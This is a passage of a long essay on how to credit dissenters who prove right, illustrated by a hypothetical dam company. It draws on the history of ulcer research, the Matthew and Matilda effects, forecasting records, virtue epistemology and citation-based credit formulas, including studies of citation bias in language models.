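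Better evidence didn't always persuade doctors. In 1919 two Japanese veterinarians, Katsuya Kasai and Rokuzo Kobayashi, passed spiral bacteria from cats' stomachs to other animals and used a syphilis drug to protect rabbits from infection. Doctors ignored this work, and Berche blames the separation between human and animal medicine. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in human stomachs and warned that the usual stain was unsuitable for detecting them. Eddy Palmer cited their paper but still used an unsuitable stain in the 1954 study that found no bacteria.

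Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that doctors had already abandoned the infection theory, though historians usually blame Palmer for its decline. Treatments aimed at stomach acid seemed to work, earlier supporters of the theory had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other researchers couldn't repeat their results. This supports George Stigler's view, since Lykoudis was offering an idea that his colleagues had some reason to think they had already tried.

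Some of the failure was his own. Gorski quotes a letter to *The Lancet* that compares him to a retail trader, treating patients one by one when he should have been persuading other doctors. But if his medicine worked even moderately well, thousands of people were better off because he acted on his view.

Warren and Marshall still deserve most of the credit for the discovery. They found the cause and made it possible for others to check it, and Lykoudis played no part in their work. He deserves credit for reaching the right conclusion and for treating patients based on it.

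Marshall was generous to his forerunners, contrary to Hanson's advice to trash them. In 2002 he edited *Helicobacter Pioneers*, a book with chapters on Lykoudis, Freedberg and others. *Nobel Laureates in Physiology and Medicine-2005* (2005) says that much of the work collected in the book had languished or vanished from scientific memory. Crediting these forerunners evidently did not hurt Marshall, since he won the Nobel Prize three years later.

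### Ana and Chloe

Ana is in a stronger position than Lykoudis or Deutsch. In her memo, she gave evidence and the clay's location, so the company could have tested her claim the same week. Nobody could compare her to a company hoarding patents. The drilling crew proved her right, but any competent crew could have done so once somebody had decided to drill there. Shor deserves a large share of the credit for his proof because it was difficult, whereas the drilling was not.

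Chloe deserves some credit even though she proved nothing. The company needed her because it didn't read its mail carefully. Unlike Hanson's cautious latecomer, she campaigned while the company's experts were still calling the dam safe. If she had waited until the drill brought up the first wet clay and then circulated the memo under a new title, she would deserve none.

Dozens of employees could have picked up the memo as Chloe did, but apart from Ana, only Ben found the seam for himself, and he took another year. That is a reason to give Ana more credit, but not to give Chloe little, because none of those dozens did pick it up, and the company was short of people willing to annoy its experts.

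The timing of Chloe's campaign matters too. Suppose again that Ana's memo wasn't enough to justify drilling until Ben's report backed it up. If Chloe began before Ben reported, she was asking for drilling that the evidence didn't yet justify, and she was partly lucky. If she began afterwards, she was asking the company to do what it should already have done.

If the company pays Chloe for campaigning as such, people will campaign for every memo, including Dev's, and the loudest campaign will win. It should pay a campaigner only if she spoke up before the test and said whose claim it was, and the test confirmed the claim. Calculating Chloe's share takes a formula, but the company can simply report that Ana found the clay and Chloe got the company to look for it.

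## How does fame distort the division?

So far, the six people who objected to the dam have been equally well known. Suppose instead that Ben is a famous professor and Ana is a junior technician. The dates and the evidence haven't changed, so Ana should still get the larger share, but the engineers would probably remember the clay as Ben's discovery. Robert Merton named this tendency the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty get more and those who have little lose it.

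### What the laureates said

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates about their work, and Merton drew on these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). The laureates repeatedly told Zuckerman that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. One physicist said that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people". Merton found this testimony convincing because the laureates benefited from the bias and had no grievance of their own.

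He describes two situations in which fame distorts credit. One is joint work, where readers credit the author they have heard of. One laureate said that if his name came first, people took his co-authors for technicians, and if it came last, they credited him anyway. Another worried that if he left his name off a student's paper, nobody would read it.

The same thing happens when two people make a discovery independently and one is better known. When one physicist was unknown, it irritated him that a famous colleague got the credit for something he had also worked out. Once he was famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton calls this a rough sort of justice because the two errors offset each other, but they do so only for people who eventually become famous.

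A famous scientist can get credit for a paper even when their name isn't on it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton quotes the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane on his student S. K. Roy, who had run important experiments on improving rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit. But Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

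The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published a joint project as two papers in the same issue of a journal, with Hubby's name first on one and Lewontin's first on the other. Lewontin was better known to the journal's readers, and his paper received about 525 citations to Hubby's 310. The two men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, but the papers' content may also have contributed, because Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's gave the results.

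These errors can build on each other. Recognition brings money, equipment and good students, which help a scientist do more good work and gain more recognition. Merton calls this cumulative advantage. In 1996 a British committee turned down a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto. Bucchi writes in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* that news of Kroto's Nobel Prize came two hours later, and that the committee reversed its decision although his proposal had not changed.

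The evidence that advantage accumulates over whole careers is mixed. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared scientists of different ages and found that inequality in both publications and citations was greater within the older groups. But when Allison and other colleagues used data on the same groups of chemists as they aged, inequality grew in publications and not in citations, which are the closer measure of credit.

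### Matilda, and who named Matthew

Merton's 1968 paper naming the Matthew effect is a fair example of it. He conceded in 1973 that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author.

The historian Margaret Rossiter thought scholars had neglected the second half of the verse, about people who lose the little they have. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993), she proposed the name "Matilda effect" for the tendency to deny women credit for their scientific work. She named it after Matilda Gage, an American suffragist who described the problem in the nineteenth century and experienced it herself.

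Rossiter gives many examples. In 1905 Nettie Stevens and Edwin Wilson both discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks credit Wilson. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and recognized in 1939 that their results amounted to nuclear fission, but Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize. Ruth Hubbard did independent research on the chemistry of vision in the 1950s. She later married George Wald, who worked on similar problems, and after he won a Nobel Prize, people credited him with her earlier work as well.

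A list of injustices can't show how common they are, and Rossiter names exceptions such as Marie Curie. But Hubbard's case is a reason to be careful with old records, because people credited her work correctly at first and changed their minds only when somebody close to her became famous.

There has even been a priority dispute over the Matthew effect. In January 2005 two letters in *Physics Today* suggested that the chemists Louis and Mary Fieser had used the term long before Merton. *Proper Citation of the Matthew Effect* (Mermin, 2005) traces the claim to a footnote in the Fiesers' 1950 textbook. The footnote quotes the verse that Merton later used, as a joke about a reaction in which the carbon atom with less hydrogen tends to lose more of it. Merton keeps the credit because the Fiesers never used the term and were not writing about scientists.

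Other critics objected to the name "Matthew effect" because the saying also appears in Mark's Gospel, which was written earlier, and because the words are Jesus's anyway. Merton replied that calling it the Jesus effect would have been a case of the Matthew effect.

### Same work, different name

Famous scientists may get more credit partly because their work is better, so isolating the effect of a name requires changing the name while keeping the work the same. Merton describes a case where this happened by accident. Lord Rayleigh, a leading British physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name was somehow missing from the manuscript. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

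*Nobel and novice* (2022) tested how an author's fame affects peer review. Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the start of his career. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
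|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, but Smith's name helped it a great deal and Inoua's hurt it. The gap was very large, though this was one paper in one field, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that the size of such biases varies across fields and methods.

Researchers can study the same question using prizes and citations. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, appoints mid-career scientists as investigators, one of the highest honours at that stage. The appointment doesn't change the papers they had already written, so a sudden jump in citations to those papers would reflect the honour and not the content. In a 2014 study, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang looked for such a jump and found a small one that didn't last long.

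The honour also affected people whose work was closely related to the winners'. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2016) paired earlier papers closely related to the work of 399 winners with unrelated papers from the same issue of the same journal. Before the award, citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend. Afterwards, the related papers received about 8.4% fewer citations a year than the others, or one or two fewer for a paper that would have had 20. On average, they never recovered.

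However, papers by the winner's earlier collaborators lost no citations, and papers the winner had cited lost fewer than other related papers. In the least cited and least funded tenth of research areas, the award increased citations to related papers.

That exception may matter for dissenters, because a small, unpopular area probably benefits when one of its members becomes famous and outsiders start to take the whole area seriously. Once the area is established, the famous member draws attention away from the rest. However, a new area isn't the same as a rejected one, and these papers were on neighbouring topics and didn't make rival claims to one discovery. The result therefore shows that fame diverts attention, but only suggests that it diverts credit.

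### Could the distortion be useful?

Strevens, who also defended the priority rule, argues in *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) that the Matthew effect allocates credit fairly. Scientists generally regard the effect as a fault, including those who benefit from it. His argument depends on the idea that credit should follow what a contribution does for society. If other researchers trust a result more because its author has a strong record, they will use it sooner, and society will get more out of it than out of the same result by an unknown.

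Merton had noticed a similar benefit. Any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name was a quick way to choose which ones. He suggested that one announcement by an eminent scientist might get as much notice as several independent ones by unknown scientists.

This defence assumes that reputation is a good guide to who is right. It often is, but it is a much weaker guide when the question is whether most experts are wrong, because the most reputable people in a field usually include those experts. One of Merton's own examples is John Waterston. The Royal Society rejected his paper on the speed of molecules as "nothing but nonsense", but it later became a classic.

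The defence also makes a dissenter's credit depend on her audience, as George Stigler's argument did. By that standard, Ana would deserve little credit if the company ignored her memo because she is a technician.

Strevens is right that a trusted name can be useful. If the company drilled because Ben, a famous professor, was willing to risk his reputation on an unpopular claim, he should get some credit for that, much as Chloe gets credit for campaigning. But this is credit for getting the claim heard, and it shouldn't reduce Ana's credit for finding the clay.

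The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, defend unequal credit without claiming that it is fair. They ask whether it sends researchers to the right problems. In their model, each researcher chooses one question to work on. If k equally able researchers choose a question of importance w, and each has a chance p of solving it, then society can expect to gain:

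w × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) explain in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* that when the researchers who solve a question divide the credit equally and everyone chooses projects selfishly, society gets at least half of what the best arrangement would give it. Kleinberg and Oren showed that unequal shares can do better.

Suppose two researchers each choose one of two questions, one worth 10 points and the other worth 4, and are certain to solve the one they choose. If they split the credit equally when they solve the same question, both choose the first and get 5 points each, since moving to the second would bring only 4. Society gains 10. Suppose instead that when both solve the first question, the better-known researcher gets 9 points and the other gets 1. The less famous researcher then moves to the second question for 4 points instead of 1, and society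 gains 14.

This result isn't really an argument for fame. If the unknown researcher got the 9 points instead, the famous one would move and society would gain the same 14. Equally able researchers need some ranking to spread them out, and any ranking will do. The shares also have to suit the available questions. Carmon and colleagues note that working them out requires central planning, and there is no reason to expect fame to produce the right shares.

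Another reason the model fits dissenters badly is that everyone in it agrees on how important each question is and how likely somebody is to solve it, while a dissenter disputes those judgments. If her colleagues think the second question is worthless, she gets no credit for solving it until they change their minds, and by then a better-known researcher may have started working on it, as Robin Hanson predicts. The model's finding that an unknown researcher gives up less by leaving a crowded topic still applies, because she would have got little credit there anyway.

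### Reading credit from citations

One might hope to avoid the bias by using a formula. Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, devised an algorithm that divides the credit for a joint paper among its authors. It ignores the order of their names and uses only citations:

1. Find every later paper that cites the joint paper.
2. List everything that those later papers cite, including the joint paper itself, and count how many of them cite each item.
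3. Divide each item's count equally among its authors, and add up what each author of the joint paper receives.

In symbols, author i's total is:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the number of later papers that cite both item j and the joint paper, and Aᵢⱼ is author i's share of item j, such as ½ if it has two authors. Each author's share of the credit is their total divided by the sum of all the authors' totals.

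Suppose Ivy and Jack write a paper that ten later papers cite, and six of those ten also cite an earlier paper that Ivy wrote alone. Ivy gets 10 × ½ + 6 × 1 = 11, and Jack gets 5. Ivy's share of the credit is 69%, even if Jack had the idea and did most of the work.

Shen and Barabási tested the algorithm on 63 Nobel-winning papers with more than one author. In 51 of them (81%), it gave the largest shares of credit to the prizewinners. Their names were sometimes first in the author list, sometimes last and sometimes in the middle, so a rule based on name order would have missed many of them.

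In one of its failures, the algorithm gives Arthur Ashkin 40% of the credit for a paper he co-wrote with Steven Chu and gives Chu only 24%, even though Chu shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included the paper. Ashkin had already published important work on trapping particles with light, and later authors often cited it alongside the joint paper. If the algorithm counts only work published after the joint paper, Chu gets more credit than Ashkin. Ashkin won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

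The algorithm's successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Nobel committee and the scientists who cite these papers probably share the same impressions of who did what. Antony Hewish won a share of the 1974 physics prize for the discovery of pulsars, though his student Jocelyn Bell first noticed the signal. For the paper announcing the discovery, the algorithm gives Hewish 25% of the credit and Bell 19%, slightly less than it gives the third author. Shen and Barabási point out that this agrees with the committee's choice, but that agreement isn't evidence that Bell contributed less.

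The algorithm can also compare people who never worked together. Six physicists published the theory behind the Higgs boson in three papers in 1964. The algorithm ranks Peter Higgs first and Tom Kibble second, ahead of François Englert and Robert Brout, although Englert and Brout published first and Kibble's paper came last.

Shen and Barabási say they are measuring perceived contributions, not actual ones, and warn against using the algorithm alone. The same warning applies to any measure fitted to perceived credit. If scientists overlook Bell, an accurate measure of their opinions will give her too little credit, and correcting the mistake would make it score worse on the Nobel test. The algorithm might work better for flagging cases that need investigating because its shares differ widely from what dated records show.

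### What language models cite

Researchers now use language models to find and choose references, so if the models favour famous work, that will affect who gets credit. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. The references that were real had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the models' bias, since human authors also cite famous papers more often than typical ones. But *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals, and concludes that models amplify the human bias.

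Models also respond to names when they review papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) gave models identical manuscripts with randomly assigned authors. Revealing the authors' identities reduced recommendations to reject by about a quarter, and papers attributed to less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field.

Hiding the names might seem the obvious remedy. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* with 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts. In each trial, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

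All eleven models kept choosing the same papers. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with about 16% if the models had chosen at random. Each model failed to cite 2 to 20 of the papers even once, though it was shown each one about 30 times. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such pattern, but one of them did most of the work, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

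The models weren't shown who was famous, so this isn't the Matthew effect in its usual form. They may have learned from their training which papers people cite, or they may favor the same kinds of abstracts. Alemohammad and colleagues don't establish which explanation is right. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same company, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

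If the dam company removed the names from its six objections and had three language models pick the most important one, Ben's being a professor couldn't affect their choices. But the models might all pick the same one for some other bad reason, so the company shouldn't count their agreement as three independent assessments.

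## Does having been right once show good judgment?

The dam company is planning another dam in the next valley and has to decide which of its six objectors to consult. Fay was right about the last dam, but she objects to every dam, so having been right once doesn't show that she can tell a bad dam from a good one.

### How people find the ones who were right

People usually look for dissenters after the event. When a bank fails, reporters search for people who had warned about it. They find everyone who did, including those who warn about every bank, but nobody looks for people who warned about banks that are still open.

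Some dissenters who were right once will have been lucky. Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, became famous for correctly picking the winners of eight football matches. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, points out that a coin has a 1 in 256 chance of doing the same, and that thousands of pundits make predictions about a World Cup. If 2,560 of them had flipped coins, about ten would have finished with perfect records.

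Knowing that examples of success are biased doesn't do much to stop people from relying on them. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* describes an experiment in which participants saw successful firms founded either only by college dropouts or only by graduates, and then bet on a new firm. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's firm than those who saw the graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

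In research described by Chicago Booth, people who had guessed random events correctly tended to credit their own skill. They then took bigger risks and thought they could help others repeat their success. So a dissenter who was right once may be very sure of her next objection without having better grounds for it.

### Why overreacting produces famous successes

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgment. They define good judgment as accuracy averaged over many forecasts. They support this argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the records of professional economists.

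NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who take all the available information into account seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to signals predict many, so some of their predictions come true.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the sales of new products follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a "hit" is anything above 2. About 228 of every 10,000 products will then be hits. Before each launch, a forecaster sees the true sales figure plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Half the variation in what she sees is noise, so her best forecast is half of that figure. An overreactor forecasts the full figure.

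| | Hits predicted | Of those, correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 23 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Overreactor with the same information | 786 | 145 | 1.00 |
| Careful forecaster with better information | 127 | 91 | 0.45 |

The overreactor correctly predicts ten times as many hits as the careful forecaster with the same information, but more than four fifths of the hits he predicts never happen. If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular hit is about ten times as likely to be an overreactor as a careful forecaster.

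In the last row, the random error is half as large and the forecaster correctly allows for it. She correctly predicts far more hits than the other careful forecaster, so among careful people a correct bold prediction is a good sign. Denrell and Fang's conclusion therefore depends on forecasters differing more in how they use evidence than in how much they have.

When the evidence is noisy, a forecaster with poor judgment can do better on extreme outcomes than one with good judgment. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares a simulated forecaster who made the best use of the evidence with an "extremist" who took the same forecasts and always added a large fixed amount. Over 10,000 outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against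 1.35. The paper also shows that with much less noise, the ideal forecaster does better on the extreme outcomes too.

So a dissenter who predicts a stock market crash is in a different position from one who finds a mistake in a calculation. Ana is more like the one who found the mistake if she dug up wet clay at the site, and more like the one who predicted the crash if she inferred the clay from the shape of the hills.

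Lerch and colleagues warn that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. Forecasters who don't predict one may suffer for it. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2014, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals in 2015. The remedy is to sort cases by what people predicted instead of by what happened, which for someone who predicts earthquakes means collecting all of their predictions and counting how many came true.

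### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

Denrell and Fang tested their idea on economists in a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey. According to a *Boston Globe* account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they took forecasts by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number and highest proportion of extreme outcomes had by far the worst record overall.

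In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) describes an analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes but missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. He also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to expect high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

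In the laboratory experiments, too, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their successes.

The survey data cover only three years, with no financial crisis, and 20% is a loose standard for "extreme". If the average forecast for an interest rate is 2%, a forecast of 2.4% would count. The result is also partly arithmetic, because anyone who often strays from the average forecast will do badly in years when the average is about right. Denrell and Fang could fairly reply that this is their point, but three such years can't show who does best when the consensus is badly wrong.

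Averages may be a poor guide. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts occasionally miss by so much that their average error may never stabilize, however many forecasts we collect. A few enormous misses could account for much of that 41.5%.

Some of the economists may also have been bold on purpose. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the same newspaper's panel to study whether forecasters have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy requires. Denrell says he chose these forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic, but they may still have wanted to stand out. An economist who makes a wild forecast to get attention may have good judgment, though her clients still shouldn't rely on the forecast.

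There is independent evidence that forecasters overreact. Halperin and Mazlish looked at average economic forecasts from 89 countries and found that unusually high ones tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. So the mechanism is probably real, even if the *Wall Street Journal* data alone would be weak evidence for it.

### Fay and Ana over a hundred claims

Suppose the company looks back over 100 claims by its experts, and 5 of them proved false. Fay objected to all 100, while Ana objected to 6 and was right about 3.

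| | Fay | Ana | Someone who never objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 95 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of objections that were right | 5% | 50% | none made |
| Total mistakes, including false claims missed | 95 | 5 | 5 |

Fay comes out ahead if the company counts how often each dissenter was proved right. But her objection leaves a claim's chance of being false at 5%, so it carries no information. An objection from Ana raises that chance to 50%. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Ana's record, since someone picking six claims at random would have only about a 1 in 850 chance of including three or more false ones.

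The value of a correct objection as evidence of judgment depends on how the company finds it. If the company picks one of a person's objections at random, it is ten times as likely to find a correct one with Ana as with Fay. But if it starts from a claim that proved false and asks who objected, it will find Fay every time and Ana only 60% of the time. Being right about the claim is therefore good evidence of judgment in the first case and slightly bad evidence in the second. Journalists and historians nearly always start from the claim that proved false.

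Counting every mistake equally is unfair to Ana, however, because missing a false claim is usually much worse than checking a true one. Her three false alarms and two misses make five mistakes, as many as somebody who never objects would make. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the penalty is 50 for never objecting, 23 for Ana and 95 for Fay. Fay's record becomes better than Ana's only when a miss is more than 46 times as bad as a false alarm. A company for which misses are that bad should check every claim, which it can do without Fay.

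Instead of using a single total, researchers who study rare events often compare the share of real events that a method catches with how often it raises false alarms. *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems* (2014) notes that this comparison is thought not to depend on how common the events are, although it needs enough events to be accurate. Ana caught 60% of the false claims and objected to about 3% of the true ones. Fay objected to 100% of both.

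A dissenter can raise some false alarms and still be worth hearing. Scientific American repeats the economist Paul Samuelson's 1966 joke that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions." Taken literally, the indexes were right five times out of nine, a slightly better record than Ana's.

### Does a lucky true belief deserve credit?

Some philosophers think credit is part of what it means to know something. Greco (2003), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, argues that when we call something knowledge, we give the person credit for getting it right through her own abilities and not dumb luck. Wayne Riggs, quoted in encyclopedia.com's *Virtue Epistemology*, says the amount of credit depends on how far the person's abilities, powers and skills were responsible for the true belief.

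Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Fay's objection to the dam was only accurate, while Ana's was apt, assuming she read the evidence properly.

Dev's belief was accurate and may have been adroit, if he made a competent calculation from bad rainfall figures, but it wasn't apt. He resembles Mary in an example the encyclopedia takes from Linda Zagzebski. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that he is her husband and so that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be dozing in another chair, out of sight. Most philosophers would say that Mary doesn't know her husband is there, although she is right and had a good reason.

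Lackey objects that people know many things for which they deserve little credit. In her example, a visitor to Chicago asks the first adult he sees for directions to a famous tower and gets correct ones. He then knows where the tower is, mostly thanks to the stranger. If his small contribution is enough for credit, it is hard to see why Mary, who used her eyes competently, shouldn't get some too. If it isn't, then knowledge doesn't require credit. Greco's *Virtue epistemology* (2021) describes one reply that treats such knowledge as a joint achievement of the speaker and the hearer.

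Chloe knew about the clay because Ana had told her. If she simply believed the first memo she picked up, she deserves about as much credit for her judgment as the visitor in Lackey's example. She deserves a good deal more if she read all six objections and saw that only Ana's had evidence behind it.

A harder case is a person who used real skill but could easily have been wrong. In another well-known example, Henry points at a barn and calls it a barn, unaware that it is the only real one in a county full of convincing fakes. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks Henry doesn't know that it is a barn. Some philosophers disagree, and in experiments most non-philosophers do too.

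Ana would be like Henry if the valley were full of grey silt that looks just like clay and she had happened to sample the one patch of real clay. She could fairly keep her credit for finding the seam, but the company shouldn't trust her to recognize clay in the next valley if it is full of silt too.

Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that makes success at least highly likely in normal conditions. One bullseye can't establish that an archer has this disposition. To find out, we have to watch her shoot more arrows, or at least look closely at how she shot this one.

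### When the experts had good reasons

The experts who rejected a correct view may have shown good judgment too. Denrell gives the example of people who predicted that Elvis Presley or the Beatles would fail. They were wrong, but the evidence at the time probably supported them.

In *Scientific Dissent*, Hook makes the same argument about science. He builds on the biologist Gunther Stent's idea of a premature claim, which is one that scientists can't connect to what their field already accepts through a simple series of logical steps. Scientists receive many such claims and most are wrong, so Hook thinks scientists should ignore or reject these claims until somebody finds supporting evidence of a different kind. He thinks the early scepticism about Warren and Marshall's bacterium is defensible on these grounds, as is the neglect of Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi's team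 might have split the atom. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought other scientists had been right to reject one of his own theories, which later proved correct.

This is a good defence of the experts, but it doesn't always count against the dissenter. Warren had seen the bacteria in his own samples, and most of his critics hadn't. Two people with different evidence can disagree and both be reasonable. There is more reason to doubt a dissenter's judgment if she had the same evidence as everyone else, ignored their good objections and turned out to be right anyway. So it helps to ask what she knew or noticed that the experts had missed.

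Hook's other examples suggest that success in one field is a poor guide to judgment in another. Linus Pauling was one of the great chemists of the twentieth century, but he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. Investigators at the Mayo Clinic tested this and found no benefit. Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV and later claimed that DNA solutions gave off electromagnetic signals after he had diluted them until no DNA could remain.

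Hook was replying to Henry Bauer, who had picked these cases to argue that scientists dismiss minority views automatically. Because the cases were picked for that purpose, they can't show how common such failures are. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, mentions an unpublished study in which people who were bad at judging how confident to be were also more likely to believe in the paranormal. This suggests that some part of good judgment does carry over from one subject to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has scored experts' forecasts for many years, also finds that good forecasters share some general traits. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, they know many small things, distrust grand schemes and are modest about their own forecasting. Velikovsky doesn't fit this description, since he used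 one comet to explain much of ancient history.

### Dissent that happens only once

A defender of lone dissenters might say that none of this applies to somebody who dissents once in a career and nearly loses her job over it, because she has no record of objections to count. Many important dissenters are like her, so this is a serious reply.

A person who objects once has usually also agreed many times. Suppose she examined 100 claims, five of them false, and objected only to one of the false ones. She raised no false alarms, and an objection to a claim picked at random would have had only a 5% chance of being right. That is some evidence of judgment, even though she missed the other four false claims. The evidence is much weaker if the company found her by searching through hundreds of people who had each objected once.

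The risk of objecting also matters. Fay would be unlikely to make 100 objections if each one put her job at risk, so people who dissent when it is risky probably have stronger reasons. Denrell, Liu and Maslach argue in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (2023) that success in adverse circumstances can be especially impressive, particularly when an early failure greatly reduces the chance of later success.

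However, cranks also suffer for their views, so a willingness to do so shows that someone is sincere but is much weaker evidence that they are right. Peter Duesberg, a respected cancer researcher, denied that HIV causes AIDS and kept doing so even as many scientists came to treat him as a pariah. Hook says that the South African government followed Duesberg's advice and that this led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths.

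Investors make a different objection to counting. Notes On Liberty's *The Paradox of Prediction* (2019) quotes the fund manager Howard Marks, who wrote that extreme predictions are rarely right but are the ones that make big money. Suppose a bet pays back 20 times the stake and has a 10% chance of winning. Somebody who makes many such bets will lose nine times out of ten and still double her money on average. Her judgment is excellent if she knew the chance was about 10%. If she thought it was 90%, she badly misjudged the bets and made money only because the payout was so large.

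When there is only one dissent to go on, the best evidence of good judgment is usually the argument itself. FT Alphaville defends Nouriel Roubini, an economist famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, by arguing that his 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund was impressive for its strong reasoning. It says people would have learned something from the speech about how housing and finance were connected even if the recession had been milder. A reader could have checked that reasoning in 2006, before anyone knew the outcome.

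### What to write down

The company should therefore record every objection when it is made, including those that turn out to be wrong, along with the date, the person's confidence and their reasons. It also needs to record which claims each person examined and didn't object to. Otherwise it can't tell whether Ana said nothing about a sound claim because she had checked it or because she was on holiday.

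The dates stop people from falsely claiming after the drilling that they had doubts all along. A stated confidence shows whether someone was certain of a fault or only thought it was worth a quick check, and the company can grade that confidence later with a scoring rule. The reasons matter most for people with few objections. If the company knows only that Dev and Ana each called one dam unsafe, it can't distinguish between them without their reasons.

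Most historical dissenters left no such record. Historians can't list every diagnosis on which Lykoudis disagreed with his colleagues, so they can credit him with being right about ulcers but can't be sure how good his judgment was in general. The company can easily do better. It should ask Ana about the next dam, and read Fay's objection only if she gives a reason that wouldn't apply to every other dam.

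## Can a formula divide the credit?

With good records, the company knows whose advice to take on the next dam, but it still has to divide the money it set aside for the people who warned it about this one. Several formulas exist for dividing the proceeds of joint work, and they give very different answers even for only three people.

Suppose the company finds the seam only if Chloe campaigns and at least one of Ana and Ben has reported the evidence. For any group S of these people, let v(S) be 1 if the company would have found the seam with only the members of S contributing, and 0 otherwise. Then v is 1 for Ana and Chloe, for Ben and Chloe, and for all three together, and 0 for every other group. Game theorists call v the value function.

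### Leaving one person out

The simplest rule, leave-one-out, gives each person the difference between what everyone achieved and what the others would have achieved alone:

Leave-one-out credit = v(everyone) − v(everyone else)

The company would have found nothing without Chloe, so she gets 1. It would have used Ben's report without Ana, so Ana gets 0, and Ben gets 0 for the same reason.

This shows whether the company could have managed without a particular person. But it is a poor way to divide credit, because Ana and Ben get nothing even though the company needed one of them. The result is worse if the company reads its mail and doesn't need Chloe. Then Ana and Ben are the only participants, each makes the other unnecessary, and under this rule the company owes nobody anything for finding the seam. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019), which designs a market where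 companies buy data to improve their predictions, rejects leave-one-out for this reason. Two sellers with identical data would each get zero, however valuable the data was.

### The Shapley value

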